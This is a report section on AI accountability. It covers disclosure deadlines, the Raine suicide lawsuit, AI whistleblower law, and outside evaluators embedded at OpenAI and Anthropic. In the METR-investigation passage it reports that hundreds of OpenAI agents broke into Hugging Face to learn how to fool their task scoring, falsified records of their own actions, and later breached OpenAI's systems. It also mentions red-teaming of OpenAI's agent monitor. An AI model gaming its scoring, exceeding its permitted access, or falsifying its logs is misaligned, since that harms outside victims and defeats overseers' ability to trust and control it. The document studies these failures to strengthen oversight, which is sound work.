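The Medicare breach happened before the targets existed, so it can't show whether OpenAI keeps to them. Outsiders can judge that only if each new disclosure includes the dates when a person or monitor first flagged the behaviour, when staff confirmed it, and when the company told those affected.

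Twelve business days, or at least 16 calendar days, is also a long time for a victim to wait. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was over in about three days. Twelve business days may be reasonable for a careful public report, but a company whose systems an agent has entered should hear the same day, even if the message contains little more than a date and an address.

Another weakness of a deadline that starts at detection is that it never starts if nobody reads the transcript, so a developer could meet every target by not searching. In the Philadelphia case, telling the police on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by nine days. Requiring staff or a model to review every test with internet access within a week would have shortened it by at least 65 days. Developers should set targets for searching as well as reporting, and publish how many transcripts they searched and what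 they searched for.

### Flagged messages in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in a California court. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week to more than 20. It also alleges that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

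OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 court reply. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he breached its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

Both accounts of the flags could be true. ChatGPT could have repeatedly recommended a helpline while no person at OpenAI knew that the same teenager kept returning to the subject. If the complaint is right, detection took seconds, but the resulting score never reached a person. Similarly, the police website had marked the homicide tip as spam, and no one there learned that an AI system had written it.

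Twenty flags in a week from one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag, which a novelist or a student writing an essay might trigger. A system that scores each message separately, and responds to each with the same advice, misses the pattern. Counting the flags for each account would be technically simple.

Deciding what to do next is harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million teenagers use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are in serious danger in a given week. A system that identifies 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would produce about 900 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones. Phoning the police about every alert would do a great deal of harm. But about 45 trained full-time reviewers could read them all, spending ten minutes on each, and a company of OpenAI's size can afford that.

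In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls under which reviewers look at signs of acute distress and can notify a parent. The controls only work if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts, so they don't help a teenager whose parents don't know about the conversations. A parent also isn't always the right person to tell, since some teenagers are in danger at home. In those cases, the reviewer needs someone else to call and the authority to call them.

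## Whistleblowing by laboratory staff

Staff who see a failure can't always get their own company to act on it. A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who then takes the concern further, to its directors, a government agency or the public. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of the exit agreement on 17 May in Vox (2024). Its non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses had no end date, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Former employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Piper put the equity's likely value in the millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

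People who signed the agreement could not talk about it, so the public could not hear much about it until somebody refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by not signing.

OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked about this, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the exit documents had included a provision about "potential equity cancellation". In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about it and should have. Documents that became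 public soon afterwards gave the company broad power over employees' equity and bore his signature, though he may not have read them closely.

A threat to cancel that much equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, so it is also a weak defence that OpenAI never took anyone's. On 23 May, six days after the article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Those released could now say that they thought OpenAI was careless, but the release did not allow them to publish confidential test results.

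### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Its main complaint was that confidentiality agreements kept employees from filling this gap, because they barred them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

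Ordinary whistleblower law did not help laboratory staff much, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, such as an accountant who reports forged invoices. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release often can't name a law that the release would break, because no legislature has regulated that danger.

The letter asked companies to make four commitments. The first three were to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. The fourth, and most controversial, was not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before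 going public.

Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while still working for one of the companies. Even after OpenAI withdrew its threat, its staff evidently did not feel safe putting their names to a request for permission to speak.

### An engineer in California

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer in California tests the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot on 20,000 photographs of medicine labels. The model drops the decimal point in 20 of them. She asks her manager to delay the release, but he says a fix can wait for the next version.

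The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague covered by the same rules who has the authority to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real.

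But the danger has to result from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

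The engineer's result fails both tests. If businesses using the model answer five million questions about doses a year, and one answer in a thousand is wrong, there are 5,000 wrong answers. If 2% of those seriously injure a child, 100 children are injured each year. That is twice the number in the law, but each injury is a separate incident, and misreading a label is not one of the three ways the law lists. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, calls the 50-death threshold unprecedented. New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person, so the engineer would be better protected there.

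SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could include everyone who works on information security or only a handful of people on the safety team, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. An engineer who tests medical accuracy would probably not be covered. Contractors are not covered, although companies often hire them to attack models and evaluate their safety. Early drafts covered a wider group that included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

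The engineer's best option in California is an older law that protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation. If the company advertises that the model reads medicine labels reliably, she could report the advertisements as misleading. SB 53 expands what employees can report under this older law by placing new duties on companies. Any employee can now report that a developer has broken its own published safety framework or concealed an incident it had to disclose. That helps the engineer only if her company has broken such a duty, and releasing a model that misreads one label in a thousand may not break any.

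The threshold would also have been an obstacle to more alarming warnings. An OpenAI employee who told the attorney general in May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet would have been describing the right kind of danger, since the agents were escaping control. But the employee would have needed reasonable cause to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the later attack on Hugging Face did not obviously come close to either.

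### The anonymous channel inside the company

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give the same group of employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

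The monthly update is probably the best part of these rules. James Reason thought that quick, useful feedback was essential to a reporting culture, and a person who gets no answer for two months knows to go elsewhere. The quarterly deadline is much too slow for some failures. If someone had reported on 27 June that OpenAI's agents were using the message board, the company could have complied with the rules and still waited until September to tell its directors.

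An anonymous report can also reveal who made it. If 12 people saw the engineer's test result and only two of them objected to the release in meetings, an anonymous complaint about it points to those two. LawAI notes that the law does not forbid a company from trying to find out who reported. Employees may use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry can therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them. The law professor Lawrence Lessig favours the good-faith standard throughout, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

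Companies have a lot of freedom in designing the channel, because the law requires only a "reasonable" process. A company may send reports to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who approved the release. It could also let every employee report any safety concern, which would give the engineer a way to report and make each reporter harder to identify. The law requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights each year or display a notice at work. It doesn't require them to publish the internal policy, so someone deciding where to work would have to rely on what a company chooses to reveal.

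An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she was dismissed and shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule is strong because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. The state's penalty is weak by comparison. The maximum is $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that the law classifies as large.

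SB 53 addresses only part of the problem with OpenAI's exit agreements. It bars developers from using contracts to stop covered staff from making the reports it protects, but those reports go to the authorities or to people inside the company. The law does not expressly protect someone who warns the public, even in an emergency, so it would not by itself prohibit a contract that banned only public criticism.

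### Brussels and Washington

In late November 2025 the European Commission opened a reporting tool run by its AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. Each person also gets a secure inbox, where officials can ask questions and report progress without learning the person's identity (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

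The engineer could send her 20 misread labels to the AI Office through the Commission's whistleblower tool if her employer's model falls within the office's remit. The office may not be able to act on them, because the tool is for violations of the AI Act and a bad test result is not necessarily a violation. Legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), so users had to rely on secrecy for the tool's first eight months. Even now, European employment protection would probably be little help to someone dismissed in San Francisco.

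The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the US Senate, would suit her much better. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and the danger need not involve breaking any law. A flaw that gives children ten times the right dose would have a good chance of qualifying, especially after a manager had declined to fix it.

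The bill covers contractors and former staff, and it applies to employers in general, not only those that train the largest models. A pharmacist at the pharmacy could therefore use it too, although the pharmacy might argue that its chatbot falls under an exception for common commercial products with AI built in. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a manager. Employees who won a retaliation case would get their jobs back, along with twice their lost pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into private arbitration first.

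Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and it went to committee the same day. It was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

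| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Would it cover the engineer's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Any employee | A violation of law | Only if something about the release was illegal |
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for risks of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 | No |
| EU reporting tool | People professionally connected to a developer | A violation of the AI Act | Unclear |
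| Federal bill, if passed | Current and former employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger, a violation of federal law or a security weakness | Probably |

### Dismissals and lawsuits

No public count exists yet of how often staff have used SB 53. California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures every year from January 2027. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that staff saw few catastrophic dangers, that they were afraid to report them, or that most of what worried them did not meet the law's threshold.

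The cases that have become public are mostly disputes about dismissals. Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, says that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. Kim sued in June 2026, and Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his claim that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". Kim's complaint was about the safety of the chatbot Grok, but saying that something illegal would follow helps to bring it under the older California law. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

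In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that coworkers form their own views about why the person was dismissed.

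OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as involved in investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (summarised in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers published a letter about their dismissal. They believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

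Both explanations could be partly true, since a company can have a sensible confidentiality rule and enforce it more strictly against its critics. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who mishandled similar information but had not criticised the company. If it only warned them, the researchers' account becomes much more plausible.

If the researchers did share information with a safety organisation, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect that disclosure, however serious the danger. The 2024 letter had asked companies to let staff take concerns to independent organisations of this kind, but lawmakers did not include them among the protected recipients. Any concerns that the three raised with their own managers might still be protected. In that case, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them for sharing the information even if they had not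 raised those concerns.

These cases are a biased sample, because when a manager listens to an engineer and delays a release, there is no lawsuit or news story. So they can't show how often internal warnings work. In at least a few cases, people who kept objecting lost their jobs. Whatever the real reasons for the job losses, their colleagues will have noticed.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees can also speak as a group. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, staff at several leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could easily predict how much this would speed up progress. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately pac[ing] the frontier of automated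 AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies also endorsed the statement (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

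That is about a hundred times as many people as signed the 2024 letter, but they took a much smaller risk. The earlier letter accused the signatories' employers of silencing them. The new one asked the government for something the employers also wanted, partly because no laboratory felt able to slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained. Employees whose chief executive had already signed risked little by adding their names.

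The signatures are good evidence that concern about the pace of AI is widespread among the people building it, which would be useful to a government deciding whether to prepare for a slowdown. But a statement that more than a thousand people at competing companies can sign cannot include one company's confidential test results, so an investigator could not use it to find a particular flaw. The engineer could not use it to stop the release of a model that misreads doses either. She could instead ask the other people who saw her result to sign a joint memo to the directors. The company would find it harder to dismiss 12 people than one, and none of them would have to worry about being singled out as the person who complained.

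### Secrets, false alarms and inexpert officials

Companies have good reason to keep some information secret. A report about a jailbreak or a security weakness could help an attacker, and details of a new training method could help a competitor. These risks justify limits on what employees can publish, but they are a much weaker argument against confidential reports to a government. SB 53 exempts staff reports from California's public records law, and officials who pass one on to another agency must strongly consider trade secrets and security. The federal bill carries a greater risk of leaks because it would allow reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they keep secrets. Designating one or two committees with secure facilities to receive the reports instead would reduce that risk.

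Employees can also be wrong. The engineer has good evidence about the error rate, since 20 errors in 20,000 labels put the true rate between about 0.6 and 1.5 per thousand. But, like most laboratory staff, she doesn't know how customers use the model. Her alarm is exaggerated if pharmacists check every dose, and her manager may not know whether they do. A standard of reasonable belief handles this problem fairly well, because it protects employees who make honest mistakes but still lets companies discipline those who invent a danger. Using the internal channel first would also catch many mistakes with little effort, if someone at the company finds out how the pharmacies work.

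Damage to trust is a more serious worry. A company that fears leaks may show its test results to fewer people, and staff who expect an investigation may stop writing down their doubts. Either would make it harder for warnings to spread within the company, a problem OpenAI already had in the summer of 2026. LawAI describes one way the law encourages companies to tell staff more. Staff can go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe the company has failed to report an incident on time, so a company that has already reported it has a reason to tell them.

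The officials who receive reports currently lack expertise, as critics object, and LawAI thinks they also lack powers. It says the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. An employee could therefore risk their career to warn someone who cannot evaluate the warning or act on it. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, reply that the law forces the attorney general to deal with the problem, and that the office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. They also cite research finding that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblowers seriously.

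Ganz and Koch both work on protecting whistleblowers, so they have reason to be hopeful, but the point about internal policies is good. A manager is more likely to read the engineer's test results carefully today if he or she knows that a competent official may read them next month. An expert in the attorney general's office could quickly tell whether the engineer's test was sound, but the attorney general would still need to show that the release broke a law in order to delay it.

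## Outside investigators and evaluators working inside laboratories

An outside expert working inside a laboratory can ask for records and question staff, while California's attorney general has to wait for an employee to report something. OpenAI let in three such experts 16 days after its agents' attack on Hugging Face ended, and by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to longer stays by outside experts.

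### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the attack, and that evening three investigators started work at OpenAI's offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

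The return visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could miss agents that had used the message board without attacking anyone. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI also gave them a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files. As a check, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

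About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. Many had been given unintentionally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scoring software. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although their reasoning showed they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

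Agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this but could not rule out subtler cases. Anyone who searches old transcripts for failures, as Anthropic did, has to assume the record is mostly true.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also barred the investigators from examining OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned remedies, and how training had produced the behaviour. The alert of 27 June fell within this period, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, and the investigators had no mandate to judge the advice to let the test continue.

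A narrow scope made sense for a two-day visit to a company in the middle of an emergency. It is harder to defend for the later visits, when the investigators could have interviewed the on-call staff. Because of that scope, they wrote bluntly about the agents but included almost nothing about the people who were supposed to watch them.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the visit. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report. METR also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone.

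### Too much for three people to read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. A transcript of three million tokens is roughly 2.25 million words, which would take 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours in total, enough to read only one such transcript in full.

The investigators therefore had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one described the use of stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The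 investigators checked what they could, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught any. A model from another developer could have repeated part of the work. OpenAI might not want a competitor to process its transcripts, but it could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. If the two models disagreed about a transcript, a person could read the relevant part.

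### Wanting to be invited back

METR disclosed in a footnote that the investigators had worried "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. This concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

It was honest of METR to say so, but readers cannot tell which decisions it meant. The concern probably affected the tone, and how hard METR resisted redactions, more than the count of attacking agents. METR could keep a list of such decisions and give it to a body that doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill, such as a government institute. That body could then say whether the decisions had changed anything important.

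The critic SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent, has too few staff and has only such authority as a company could take away. Gyges was writing about Anthropic, but the argument applies at least as well to the OpenAI investigation, where the company set the scope, supplied the data and decided how long the investigators could stay. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that some METR staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges quotes this acknowledgement and says an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

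METR's reply, as far as its published policies provide one, is mainly about its funding. METR says it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free tokens from them. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if it lost any one laboratory's goodwill. The earlier *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

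This addresses the suspicion that OpenAI bought a favourable report, but not the worry about access, because METR can't investigate a company that refuses to let it in. The investigation was independent in that METR reached its own conclusions about the questions it was allowed to ask, but a court or regulator would want more independence than that.

### Longer stays at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders have traditionally tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive the people who control them, wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

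In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", and included reporting incidents among their tasks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to do this with METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

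Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. The agreements that followed, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. They cover METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
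|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A few models, selected tests, many old transcripts | Models' internal workings |
| Scope | Anthropic's risk assessments | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether anyone would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | How well OpenAI's tests detect misbehaviour | Monitoring and debugging of training |
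| Publication | METR's own reports, no veto | Two reports | METR's own findings | Own report, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can ask, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information | Confidential information |
| Delay | Unclear | OpenAI can ask | OpenAI can ask | OpenAI can ask | OpenAI can ask |
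| Payment | None, but free tokens | Unclear | None, under METR's policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Unclear |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

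The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of these terms. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another such model, it could not tell the public, though it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report and hear disputes. Telling the committee is useful because its members have authority, but Hugging Face, the next potential victim or a regulator would find out only if the committee chose to tell them.

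Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreements but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems right. OpenAI told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Employees who want to talk

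Access to people matters as much as access to data. An evaluator could see from the May logs that agents were exchanging messages, but would have to talk to staff to learn that one team had noticed and the incident leaders hadn't heard.

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves a list of employees who may speak to the evaluators. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, NPR reports, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. The evaluators can ask OpenAI to add people to the list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Reading those messages would probably be the quickest way to learn which employees had concerns and what they were.

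These rules make the evaluators nearly useless to an employee who is afraid to raise a concern openly. An engineer who thinks her manager is ignoring a dangerous result can't quietly tell the Apollo researcher at the next desk, because the company would learn that she had tried. OpenAI needs to stop staff from casually passing on trade secrets, but it could let any employee talk to an evaluator in confidence about safety and restrict what the evaluator publishes instead.

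Apollo also cannot publish something an employee has said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### Evidence that only METR has seen

METR's first long stay at Anthropic began before Amodei's promise and ran from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 140 working days of staff time, compared with 18 at OpenAI in the summer.

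METR's staff were studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic, rather than METR, found the false homicide tip in September, while METR's staff were in the building. Resident evaluators will mostly find problems of the kind they came to study. Their presence can also help indirectly, as it did when gathering records for METR led Anthropic's staff to the fourth break-in.

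METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing.

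On 27 November, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied a week later that the company could not provide the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason is serious, since a recipe for faster AI research would be dangerous as well as valuable. But the committee has to trust METR's judgement on a question where experts can easily disagree. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators at OpenAI, made a related argument in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra warns against relying on opaque judgements when setting safety standards, because the science of losing control of AI is young and has no settled methods.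 A possible compromise is to let the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, read the full report and tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions.

METR's right to publish has still been of some use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low. It added that those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An employee who published that opinion without permission could have lost their job.

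Evaluators can also find flaws that the company can then repair. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A bug bounty produces similar findings, but testers working from outside the company could not have reached this system.

### What bank examiners can do

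Amodei compared the new evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. The similarity is mostly that both work on site. American law lets the examiner of a national bank look into all its affairs and question its officers under oath. The banking agencies can subpoena documents, order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime that carries up to five years in prison.

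METR doesn't have the powers of a bank examiner. If Anthropic refuses to give it a document, METR can complain publicly. If METR's staff saw agents breaking out of a test, they could call someone at Anthropic, but they would have no legal right to stop the test. Anthropic and OpenAI also made their agreements with METR voluntarily and could decline to renew them, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

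The evaluators do have one advantage over bank examiners in that they can publish their findings. Bank examination reports are confidential by law, so depositors usually don't learn what examiners think of a bank until it has failed. METR told the public about Anthropic's early-warning threshold within four months of the date its assessment covered.

Bank examiners have not always been tough, despite their legal powers. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim described a culture of deference to the banks, in which staff were afraid to speak up. One supervisor said they had seen colleagues captured by a bank within weeks of starting work there.

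The New York Fed then hired more outspoken examiners, including Carmen Segarra. It assigned her to Goldman Sachs and fired her in 2012 after seven months. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Leniency can have causes other than bribery or hope of a better job. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied American banks that state and federal supervisors examined in turn. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often. The researchers found no sign that state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. METR's worry about discouraging future invitations is similar, since a well-meaning evaluator can go easy on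 a company for reasons other than personal gain.

Supervisors can also find problems and fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Its supervisors had powers that METR lacks, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems quickly.

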